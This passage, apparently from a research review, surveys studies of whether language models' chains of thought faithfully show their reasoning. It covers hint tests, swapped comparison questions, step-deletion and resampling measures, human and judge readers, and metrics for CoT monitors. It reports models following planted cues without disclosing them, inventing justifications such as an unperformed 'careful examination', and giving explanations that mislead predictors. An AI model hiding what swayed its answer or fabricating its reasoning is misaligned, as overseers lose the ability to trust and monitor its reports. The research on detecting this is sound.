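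Gema and colleagues had mixed results with a similar instruction that told models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap between user and tool cues narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models followed more user cues without disclosing them, rather than because they disclosed more tool cues.

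### Contradictions without a planted cue

All of these experiments depend on a cue that a researcher inserted. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful chains in response to ordinary questions. They asked models to compare two things, such as whether film X came out later than film Y, and then swapped the two. If the release dates differ, a consistent model must answer yes to one version and no to the other.

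Researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly said no, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. When they asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it often incorrectly said no again, and its chain argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either chain might convince someone who saw it alone. Over 200 attempts at each question, the model answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second.

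The researchers wrote 4,834 such pairs and had each model answer every question ten times. Because a model can contradict itself by accident, they flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On the whole group of similar questions, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least 5%.
- The version it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

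These are some of the rates that Arcuschin and colleagues found:

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretrained only) | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

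Reasoning models did best, but their rates are shares of all pairs, whereas the hint test counts only answers that an influence changed. The low percentages therefore don't mean that their chains are faithful 99% of the time. The method also detects a bias only when it is strong enough to produce wrong answers, so it misses a bias towards yes on a question whose answer is yes. This helps to explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do so well on this test and mention only a quarter of planted hints.

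A contradiction doesn't prove that the model chose an answer first and then argued for it, because swapping the two names might lead it to recall different facts, such as a different release date for the same film, and then reason correctly from them. The researchers compared the flagged pairs to see how many contradictions this could explain. For the typical model, the facts changed but the argument didn't in about half of the pairs, so recall could explain those. Recall can't explain the 18% of pairs in which the model changed its argument while keeping the same facts, as with the salt flat.

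Chain length had almost no correlation with these contradictions (r = 0.009). Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a much larger thinking budget made it slightly worse. It sometimes declined to answer for lack of information on the small budget, but was more likely to invent reasons for a yes or a no on the large one.

The team also examined correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a very hard maths competition for university students. One problem asks for which n there are positive whole numbers a, b and c with 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer is right, but the chain contains no such examination, so the conclusion must have come from a guess, memory or some other unwritten step.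 Three reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than comparable models without reasoning training.

### When a chain mentions the cue

Step three of the hint test is deciding whether a chain credits the cue. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three ways of deciding this to the same 10,276 cases from the 12-model experiment. Searching for set phrases such as "the professor suggested" gave an overall rate of 74.4%. Having a panel of three judge models check the chains that the search missed raised the rate to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge gave 69.7%.

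The two methods' results differed most for professors' opinions, where the search with the panel gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%. They were close for hints involving a grader, at 80.6% and 77.7%. The ranking of models also depended on the method. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one method and seventh by the other, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third.

In a typical disputed chain, the model reports that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and concludes that it "also" arrives at B. The search counts this as a mention. Claude usually doesn't, because the chain presents the agreement with the professor as a coincidence and the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young considers both readings defensible, and they suit different purposes. Someone monitoring the model can learn from the chain that the model had seen a professor's opinion, which may be enough to prompt a closer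 look. But the chain is doubtful as an account of what produced the answer, because the model chose a different answer when the professor's suggestion was absent.

Even that inference is uncertain in any single case, because Young asked each question only once without a hint. When a model's answer to a question is unstable, almost any change to the prompt might change it, and some of the new answers will match the hint by chance. Young also had no human labels to check the three methods against.

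### When a chain leaves the cue out

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that researchers have been too quick to call a chain unfaithful when it omits the hint, and they call such a chain incomplete instead. A short text can't list everything that went into a computation spread over many layers, so a chain may leave out the hint and still be accurate in what it includes.

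Part of their evidence comes from sampling many chains for the same question. When the hint came from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached almost 90% for Google's small Gemma 3 model but stayed below 50% for two small Llama models. When the hint was in metadata, extra samples hardly raised that chance for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava infer that models often leave out the professor for lack of room. However, a user normally sees only one chain, and only 36% of the chains their judge model marked as mentioning the hint really did, so more samples also mean more chances of a false match.

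Their other evidence is stronger. They took chains that a model had written with a hint in the prompt but that didn't mention the hint. They removed the hint from the prompt, kept the chain, and measured how likely the model was to give the hinted answer. For professor hints, the likelihood rose on all three small models and all three sets of questions. Part of the hint's influence therefore passed through chains that didn't mention it. For metadata hints, more of the influence generally bypassed the chain.

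Suppose a teacher wrongly says that 91 is prime, and the model writes that 7 does not divide it. If the same model is given that chain without the teacher's remark, it will probably answer "prime" too. The chain is therefore part of what produced the answer, but it doesn't show why the model wrote a false statement about 7. That omission may not matter to someone checking the arithmetic, who can find the error anyway, but a reader who wants to know whether the teacher's opinion swayed the model can't find out from the chain.

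## Which written steps change the answer, and can a reader tell?

Zaman and Srivastava removed a hint from the prompt and kept the chain. Other researchers keep the prompt, alter the chain, and see whether the answer changes. These experiments directly test whether the written steps are necessary for the answer, and they also work on ordinary questions because they don't need a planted hint.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the chain

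Lanham, Chen and colleagues describe four such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). Suppose a user asks for 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the model writes "1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120" before giving its answer.

- **Truncation:** cut the chain short and ask for the answer at once. If the model still answers 120, it didn't need the missing part.
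- **Inserted mistake:** change the 120 in the chain to 100 and let the model carry on. A model that uses its chain should now answer 100.
- **Paraphrase:** have a model reword the chain. If the benefit came from a code hidden in the phrasing, accuracy should fall.
- **Filler:** replace the chain with dots. If the model only needed more tokens to compute over, dots should help as much as words.

The team ran these tests on a chat model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time.

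In one example, the model's answer depended on a mistake the researchers inserted into its reasoning chain. In the problem, 30% of a fictional people own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2%. The researchers changed the 24% in the chain to 20%. The model continued from the false figure, got 6%, found that this was not an option, and picked 4.67%.

Paraphrasing hardly affected accuracy, and dots didn't improve it, so for this model the benefit came from the text's meaning. Chains could also change answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, chains raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet truncating them changed more answers than on any other set except AQuA.

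Larger models depended less on their reasoning chains. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answer of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than that of the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on the written reasoning when it can already answer without it.

These chains averaged four sentences, but a modern reasoning model may write hundreds, and truncation works badly on long chains. Suppose a model chooses the right method in sentence 10 and finishes the calculation in sentence 60. If a researcher makes the model answer after sentence 11, it will probably be wrong. The researcher would then attribute the correct answer entirely to the calculation, although the model was almost certain to complete it once it had chosen the method.

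### Letting the model finish

Resampling avoids this problem. The researcher goes back to a point in the chain, lets the model write on from there to an answer, and repeats this many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, generated 50 continuations from each point. They measure a step's importance by its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

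Here s is the prompt plus the chain so far, and a is the next step. V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once the chain also includes step a. The advantage is how much the step changes the model's chance of ending where it did. (The researchers can also count correct answers instead of matching ones.)

In the leading example, a model is working on a competition geometry problem. At step 220 it writes "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and decides to check again, which doesn't change the probability of the final answer. At step 305 it writes "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A." This check uncovers a sign error and raises the probability from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42, which is equivalent to a rise from 26 to 47 out of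 50 continuations.

Most steps have much smaller effects, and 50 continuations give a noisy estimate. A single before-and-after comparison can reliably detect only jumps of about 28 percentage points or more, and a chain with hundreds of steps offers many chances for a false alarm. Du and colleagues therefore model the probability as a series of flat stretches with jumps between them, and pool all the continuations on each side of a jump. They call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 10 points, and they discard jumps that they can't pin to one step. When they identified consequential steps from half of the continuations and checked them against the other half, 97–99% held up.

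This definition leaves out gradual progress. If 40 steps each raise a model's chance of reaching its answer by one percentage point, none of them counts as consequential.

The team applied the method to three small Qwen3 models on six sets of maths problems, mostly with the models' thinking mode turned off. In the smallest model's chains, about 2% of steps were consequential (1.8% on one group of problems and 2.3% on another). With thinking mode on, the share was about 0.5%, but those chains were several times longer, so the lower share does not necessarily mean fewer consequential steps. For example, 2% of a 100-step chain and 0.5% of a 400-step chain are both two steps.

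Chains were less likely to contain a consequential step on easier problems. Nearly every chain had at least one on AIME, a hard school math competition, but fewer did on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH500, both of which the models found easier.

### Advantage when the prompt contains a cue

Du and colleagues also combined resampling with a hint test. They took 100 anecdotes from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where the community strongly agreed that the poster was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking mode on, judged each case twice, once as posted and once with an added line saying that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong.

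The share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. The chains were about equally long in both cases, but in most of those with the cue, the outcome barely changed from the first line to the last.

In one such response, the model discusses the author's intentions at length, then mentions the expert's view and concludes that the answer must be B. The probability of answer B was already close to 100% before the model mentioned the expert, so even that sentence did not change the answer. A standard hint test might still credit this chain for mentioning the cue.

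The method also covers cases that the hint test discards. On 37 anecdotes, the model sided with the author even without the cue, but adding the cue still sharply reduced the number of responses with a consequential step. A cue can apparently settle the outcome early even when the model would have reached the same verdict without it. However, the evidence comes from one small model and one kind of question.

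### Required steps with no advantage

A step has an advantage only if it makes the answer more or less likely than it already was. In the earlier example, a 64-layer model can't do a 200-step calculation without writing down intermediate results. If the model always writes those results correctly, every continuation from every point reaches the right answer, so all the probabilities are 100% and all the advantages are zero, even though the model needs the text.

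Du and colleagues give a similar example from logic, in which a strong model evaluates a long true-or-false expression. A line that works out one part of the expression is logically necessary, since a different result might have led to a wrong answer. But the line has no advantage if the model was always going to reach the right answer.

They derive a formula that connects a step's advantage to a comparison with the alternatives:

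advantage over other steps = advantage ÷ (1 − probability of writing this step)

Suppose a model writes a certain step 90% of the time and then reaches its answer in 95% of continuations, compared with 45% when it writes something else. The average before the step is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%, so the step's advantage over that average is only 5 points. Its advantage over the alternatives is 50 points (0.05 ÷ 0.1). The team didn't measure this second quantity because they would have had to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

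The 2% figure is the share of steps at which the outcome visibly shifted. The share of steps that the answer depended on could be much higher. The paper also reports that, with thinking mode on, the share of responses in which the correct answer was likely from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model had effectively solved more of the problems before it began to write. But the continuations include all the reasoning still to come, so a high probability at the start may only mean that the model can reliably work the problem out in the text.

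A step can also have a high advantage without logically supporting the answer. "Maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment" led to the correct answer, but it is only a suspicion, so no line of a proof would depend on it. Such a step could easily be off-path in a graph like Liu, Zhang and Lei's.

### Plans, doubts and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) came closer to comparing a written step with its alternatives. For each sentence in a chain, they generated 100 continuations with the sentence and 100 without it. From the second group, they kept only those in which the model had written something with a different meaning in its place. They then measured how much the final answers differed between the two sets. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences and came from a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

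Calculations appeared to matter most when the team forced the model to answer immediately after each sentence. When the team let the model finish its reasoning, plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, mattered more. Calculations often followed predictably from an earlier plan.

In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counts four binary digits for each base-16 digit and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. Over sentences 6 to 12, the model's chance of a correct answer falls steadily. In sentence 13 it writes that it will convert the number to decimal first, and the chance jumps. It then calculates 419,430, finds that this takes 19 binary digits, notes the conflict with 20, rechecks its arithmetic, and finds the source of the extra digit. Forcing the model to answer right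 after sentence 13 does not reveal that sentence's importance, because the model has not yet done any of the conversion.

Du and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern. In correct answers, the steps that most often affected the answer were expressions of doubt and self-checks when thinking mode was off, and calculations and expressions of doubt when it was on. They prefer their own measure to Bogdan and colleagues' measure, which doesn't show whether a step moved the model towards its answer or away from it. That earlier measure also becomes unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing, because there are few alternatives to compare.

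Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, saw similar swings in chains from competition maths. A model's chance of success often fell during a tangent and then jumped, sometimes at a step whose importance was hard to explain. In some chains, the model guessed the right answer by luck, with no relevant justification before it. But the chains did contain useful content, since a weaker model given as little as 20% of a stronger model's chain could solve problems it could not solve before.

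### Altering or deleting single steps

Resampling is expensive, since each step takes dozens of full continuations. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, instead make small changes to the numbers in a step, ask for the answer, and record how much the model's confidence in its original answer shifts. They do this twice, with the earlier steps intact and with the numbers in those steps altered too:

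score = ½ × (|shift with earlier steps intact| + |shift with earlier steps altered|)

The second measurement accounts for redundancy. If a self-check repeats an earlier result, corrupting the check may have no effect while the earlier result is intact. If the earlier result is corrupted but the check is still correct, a model that uses the check can recover.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it made almost no difference either way. On MATH, a set of competition problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative. Most were calculations, but some were self-checks. The "aha moment" in the paper's title, where a model appears to catch its own mistake, can also be decorative. Because the method changes numbers, it probably works better for calculations than for plans.

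Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, used plain deletion, which also works on commercial models. They asked 16 models to think step by step, deleted one sentence from the response, showed the model the question and the remaining sentences, and asked for the answer again. Necessity, in their usage, is the share of deletions that changed the answer. Sufficiency is the share of sentences from which the model recovered its answer when it saw only that sentence and the question. These are some of their results for classifying reviews as positive or negative and for grade-school maths:

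| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty call an answer "rigid" if it stays the same whatever happens to the steps. They call reasoning "decorative" when it improves accuracy little and few of its steps are necessary, and "scaffolding" when it improves accuracy but no particular step matters. Their example of scaffolding is Kimi-K2.5 on maths, where accuracy was 94 points higher with a reasoning chain, yet deleting a step almost never changed the answer. They apply "genuine" only to models like o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and attribute the difference to reinforcement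 learning on reasoning tasks.

The low necessity figures are believable but prove less than the labels suggest. A model that still sees the review "very, very slow" can classify it without the missing sentence. This shows that the model can do without the sentence, but not whether it used the sentence the first time. Basu and Chakraborty reply that redundancy can't explain a necessity of 0.1%, because the model would need 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. But a single direct route from the review to the answer would be enough.

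The high figures are harder to believe. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that guessed would match its earlier answer about half the time. Given the review and one sentence of reasoning, o4-mini matched its earlier answer only 1.6% of the time. On grade-school maths, where it saw the whole problem, it matched 1.7% of the time. Empty or misread responses would produce this pattern, because the scoring program would count each one as a changed answer. The paper reports one such error, in which the program misread Claude Opus's answers on a news-classification task. Fixing it cut the model's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. The claim about reinforcement learning needs a check for similar errors in o4-mini's results.

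A smaller experiment in the paper is more convincing. When a review contained one clear cue, deleting a step changed the answer for only 3–18% of steps in three of the "decorative" models. When the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", the figure rose to 28–35%. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that models rely more on the written reasoning when the answer isn't obvious. Instructing DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps, but necessity only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%.

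### Can a reader pick out the steps?

Du and colleagues tested whether judge models could pick out consequential steps, as a careful reader might try to do. Each judge saw the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, and estimated the step's advantage. The team then measured how well these estimates ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random estimates score about 0.02 on this measure, and perfect ones would score 1.

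No judge could be expected to score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of continuations. The team estimated a realistic maximum, the noise ceiling, of about 0.6 by using half of the continuations to predict the labels from the other half. The best judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored one-ninth of the ceiling on one group of problems and one-sixth on another.

Training judges for the task helped, but unevenly. On responses with a wrong final answer, the trained judges scored 0.28–0.30, about half the ceiling. On correct responses, they scored 0.065–0.10, against a ceiling of 0.51–0.64. Of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important in correct responses, only 8–16% were consequential.

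Wrong answers may be easier for the judge partly because the small model often made up its answer in the step that announced it, which is easy to spot. For correct answers, the text may not contain what the judge needs. Someone reading on from step 305 of the geometry problem can see that the model found a sign error there, but can't tell whether it would have found the error a few lines later anyway. The step's advantage depends on that. Larger trained judges did little better than small ones, which supports this explanation. However, none had more than 32 billion parameters, and a leading commercial model might do better.

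People also struggle to tell which steps matter. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), 80 university graduates read parts of chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for grade-school maths problems. Each of the 50 questions marked one sentence and four earlier ones, and participants had to choose the earlier sentence whose removal would change what the model wrote at the marked point. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Experience with AI didn't help. Even on questions where at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

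In one question, the marked sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to consider what it should find first. Many readers would instead choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of the sprints.

This test is stricter than necessary for identifying what produced the answer. Removing a phrase like that may change the order or style of what follows while leaving the solution intact, and the models solved all of these problems correctly. The experiment shows that people misjudge how one sentence leads to the next. It doesn't measure whether they can find the sentences that decided the answer, which Du and colleagues tested only with models. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look in its hidden states for signs of when it settled on an answer.

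### Clear text and useful text

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), a NeurIPS paper, appeared to contradict the idea that clearer chains are more useful to the model. DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often filled their chains with random words and nonsensical phrases, then gave coherent answers. Cutting the chains off at a legibility threshold reduced accuracy by 53%, which suggested that the models were getting some use from the gibberish.

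Much of R1's gibberish came from one of the companies that host the model for customers. The forum post *r1 cot illegibility revisited* describes repeating the experiment with a different host. R1's average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About 20% of the original chains had scored 7 or more, and none of the new ones scored above 5. In the original data, 71% of the least legible chains had ended in a wrong answer. With the new host, the overall share of wrong answers fell from 40% to 29%, so the first host was probably running a damaged version of the model.

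The paper's author accepted that the evidence didn't support some of its claims, but still argued that models can benefit somewhat from text people can't read. Illegible reasoning could be better than no reasoning but worse than clear reasoning. The author also thought, without being sure, that the QwQ results were less likely to depend on the host.

A study of training data gives better evidence that clarity and usefulness can differ. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about the timing of events in a passage. The training examples included one of four kinds of reasoning: DeepSeek-R1's own chains, summaries of those chains, explanations written after the fact, or short, correct chains generated by a program. A hundred people then rated the reasoning, 25 for each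 kind.

R1's chains produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases, but people rated them the worst. Asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave R1's chains a typical rating of 3.46 out of 5 and the program's chains 4.84, although the program's chains helped the models least. A companion paper, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), reports that people also found R1's chains tiring, rating their mental load 4.59 out of 5 on average.

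The comparison is about what helps a model learn, not whether the trained models relied on the chains they later wrote. R1's chains were also much longer, so the models trained on them had more text to learn from. Survey participants rated the chains for "faithfulness", but they did this by reading them and judging whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the passage. Jacovi and Goldberg would call this plausibility. The program's chains received the highest ratings.

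### Editing a chain for neatness

A person or judge model that shortens a chain by reading it is therefore mostly guessing about which steps mattered. If a 100-step chain has two consequential steps and 20 steps are cut at random, the chance of losing at least one of the two is about 36%. The chance could be higher, since editing for neatness removes doubts and changes of direction first, and Bogdan and colleagues and Du and colleagues found these to be unusually important.

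Measuring the steps in a chain is a better way to find the important ones than reading them. Zhao and colleagues ranked the steps in Nemotron3-Super-120B's chains by score, deleted some, and gave the model the rest. Deleting the lowest-scoring half left accuracy mostly intact, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Their method balanced length and accuracy better than asking the model to be concise or using a program that removes words it rates as unimportant. Scores of this kind can also guide training. Deleting steps based on advantage alone could still remove steps the model needs, because an intermediate result that the model always gets right has no advantage but may be essential.

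The messy chain about 91 contains the line "Small primes again." A tidy version would leave this line out because it proves nothing. But if the model had been about to stop and answer "prime", this line decided the answer, and the correct arithmetic before it, showing that 3 does not divide 91, may have made no difference. To find out, the editor would need to run the model from each line to the end 50 or 100 times.

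## Does reading the chain help an observer predict the model?

Few readers can run a model 50 times from each line of its chain, and many don't need to. A doctor who reads a model's reasoning about one patient may mainly want to know what the model would say about a similar patient ten years older. If the chain helps the doctor predict that, it contains information about the model, even if nobody can tell which steps affected the answer.

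### Guessing the answer to a related question

Researchers test this with a predictor, usually another language model. The predictor sees a question and the model's answer to it. It then guesses how the model will answer a related question, once without seeing the model's chain and once after seeing it. The goal is to match the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this counterfactual simulation. The alternative is forward simulation, where the predictor guesses the model's answer to the same question the explanation is about. According to *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the problem with forward simulation is that the explanation may give the answer away. Someone who reads "7 × 13 = 91, so 91 is not prime" knows the model's answer about 91 but may not know how it would handle 87.

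Simulatability is the amount by which the chain improves these guesses. The usual score is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with chain − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time without the chain and 80% with it. The NSG is (0.8 − 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.7), or one third, because the predictor made 30 errors per hundred guesses without the chain and the chain removed ten of them. A score of 1 means perfect prediction with the chain, and 0 means the chain made no difference. If the chain instead lowered accuracy to 64%, the score would be −0.2.

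Older kinds of explanation often failed such tests. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit examples and see how a model's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations still didn't help them predict the model's output on new examples, even for a simple linear model.

### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that language models do better as predictors. They turned records from six public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. They paired each question with one based on another real record that differed in at most two features. A seventh dataset contained dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups. In total, they used 7,000 pairs of questions, 18 models that explained their answers,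 and five predictors, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

Explanations helped the predictors with every one of the 18 models. The first two rows here are the lowest and highest scores:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
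| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The smallest models did worst, but beyond a few billion parameters size made no clear difference. Explanations helped stronger predictors less. They raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 12 for Qwen3-32B, because Gemini already guessed better without them.

The explanations in the table are the ones the models wrote for the user, not their raw chains. When Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations scored consistently higher and were much shorter, averaging 135 words against 722 for the chains. The predictors may have struggled to find the relevant parts of a long chain, and the models were instructed to state the important features only when writing the explanation. Since the explanation was a separate text with a different purpose, the result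 doesn't show that shortening a chain would make it more informative.

Raw chains can still help a predictor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured an NSG of 29.8–38.4% for the chains of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, before testing shortened chains. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with people as the predictors, and Mayne and colleagues report that its results were also positive.

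### Models that change their answers

A perfect NSG is often impossible because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. If a model answers yes in 60% of runs and no in the rest, a predictor that always guesses yes will be right 60% of the time, and no predictor can do better. If predictors are right 70% of the time without the chain and the model gives its most common answer in 90% of runs, the highest possible NSG is (0.9 − 0.7) ÷ 0.3, or about 67%.

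Mayne and colleagues estimated this ceiling for two models by asking them the same questions many times. It was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations scored 35.6%, and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, whose explanations scored 34.9%. Inconsistency therefore explains only part of the shortfall. The explanations could also have included a warning that the model was unsure and might answer differently another time, but Mayne and colleagues found none that did.

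NSG can also be low simply because the model's behaviour is easy to predict without the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated. The accuracy of a predictor that hadn't seen the rules then rose from 73.0% to 78.5%. Seeing the rules therefore improved predictions less, which lowered the NSG.

### Does the explanation have to come from the same model?

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it doesn't describe what the model did. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. The NSG fell in all five families, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 35.0% to 33.2% for the Gemma 3 models. They conclude that models have some access to their own reasons that outsiders lack.

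One pair of related questions asked whether an employee would leave. On the first question, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that the employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The second question gave the employee a longer tenure and more education, and the two models disagreed. All five predictors guessed a model's second answer correctly after reading that model's explanation of its first, and incorrectly after reading the other model's.

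But such cases account for only a small part of the benefit. The borrowed explanations scored 88–95% as high as the models' own. They came from other models, which had no access to the first model's computation, so most of the gain must come from what the models have in common, such as general information about which facts matter for heart disease.

Part of the gain also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too much change. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a switch in 17–39% of cases without the explanation and 12–20% with it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that when the answer did change, reading the chain made predictors 2–3 percentage points less accurate, whereas perfect knowledge of the model would have made them 6–10 points more accurate.

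In one of their examples, Olmo3-7B was asked whether a woman had diabetes. Its chain mentioned her low genetic risk, set it aside, and settled on her glucose level as the main factor. The model answered no, but it answered yes for an otherwise identical patient with medium genetic risk. All three predictors predicted this second answer correctly without the chain and incorrectly with it. Reading the chain may therefore make it harder to predict what would change the model's answer, at least with small models like these.

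Explanations from larger models can mislead in the same way. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, the model chose to swerve, killing the men. Across the models for which they report this figure, 6–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The average NSG was 6.0% on these moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on the diabetes questions.

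### Can a monitor tell that a cue worked?

Someone watching for a particular problem only needs to detect that problem, such as a planted cue changing an answer, and doesn't need to predict the model's behaviour in general. Melody Guan and colleagues proposed a measure of how well a monitor can do this in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). It builds on the hint test but corrects for answers that would have matched the cue anyway and for monitors that catch every influenced answer by flagging everything.

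Lewis-Lim and colleagues set out the procedure. The model answers each question many times with the cue and many times without it. A monitor, usually a language model, reads only the chain and decides whether the cue influenced the answer. The first step is to estimate how many of the cued answers, meaning those that match the cue, the cue was responsible for:

share due to the cue = (rate of cued answers with the cue − rate without it) ÷ rate with the cue

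A good monitor should flag at least this share of the cued answers, which gives the true-positive rate:

true-positive rate = share of cued answers flagged ÷ share due to the cue (at most 1)

There are two true-negative rates. One is how often the monitor correctly stays silent when there was no cue, and the other is how often it does so when there was a cue but the model gave a different answer. The final score combines all three:

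score = true-positive rate × √(true-negative rate without cue × true-negative rate with cue)

Suppose a model picks C in 20% of runs without the cue and 50% of runs with it. The cue then accounts for 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, of the C answers in cued runs. If the monitor flags 45% of all C answers in cued runs, its true-positive rate is 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75. If it also flags no runs without the cue and leaves 81% of the other answers in cued runs unflagged, its score is 0.75 × √(1 × 0.81), or 0.675. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

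*Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true-positive rate is an upper limit on the share of cue-caused answers that the monitor catches. Of 100 cued answers in the example, the cue caused 60 and the monitor flagged 45. If all 45 were among those 60, as the formula always assumes, the monitor caught 75% of the answers that the cue caused. But if the monitor flagged all 40 answers that the model would have given anyway, it caught only five of the 60, or 8%. Fu and colleagues recommend reporting both limits, and note that Guan's team published equivalent ones in October 2026. The choice of limit can matter. In one of Fu and colleagues' comparisons, the score based on the upper limit rose by 12 points after training, while the score based on the lower limit fell by 6.

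### Chain length and training

Guan and colleagues identified reasoning length as an important influence on monitorability, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026). They also found that monitorability often rises early in outcome-based reinforcement learning, although it is not rewarded, and then levels off or declines.

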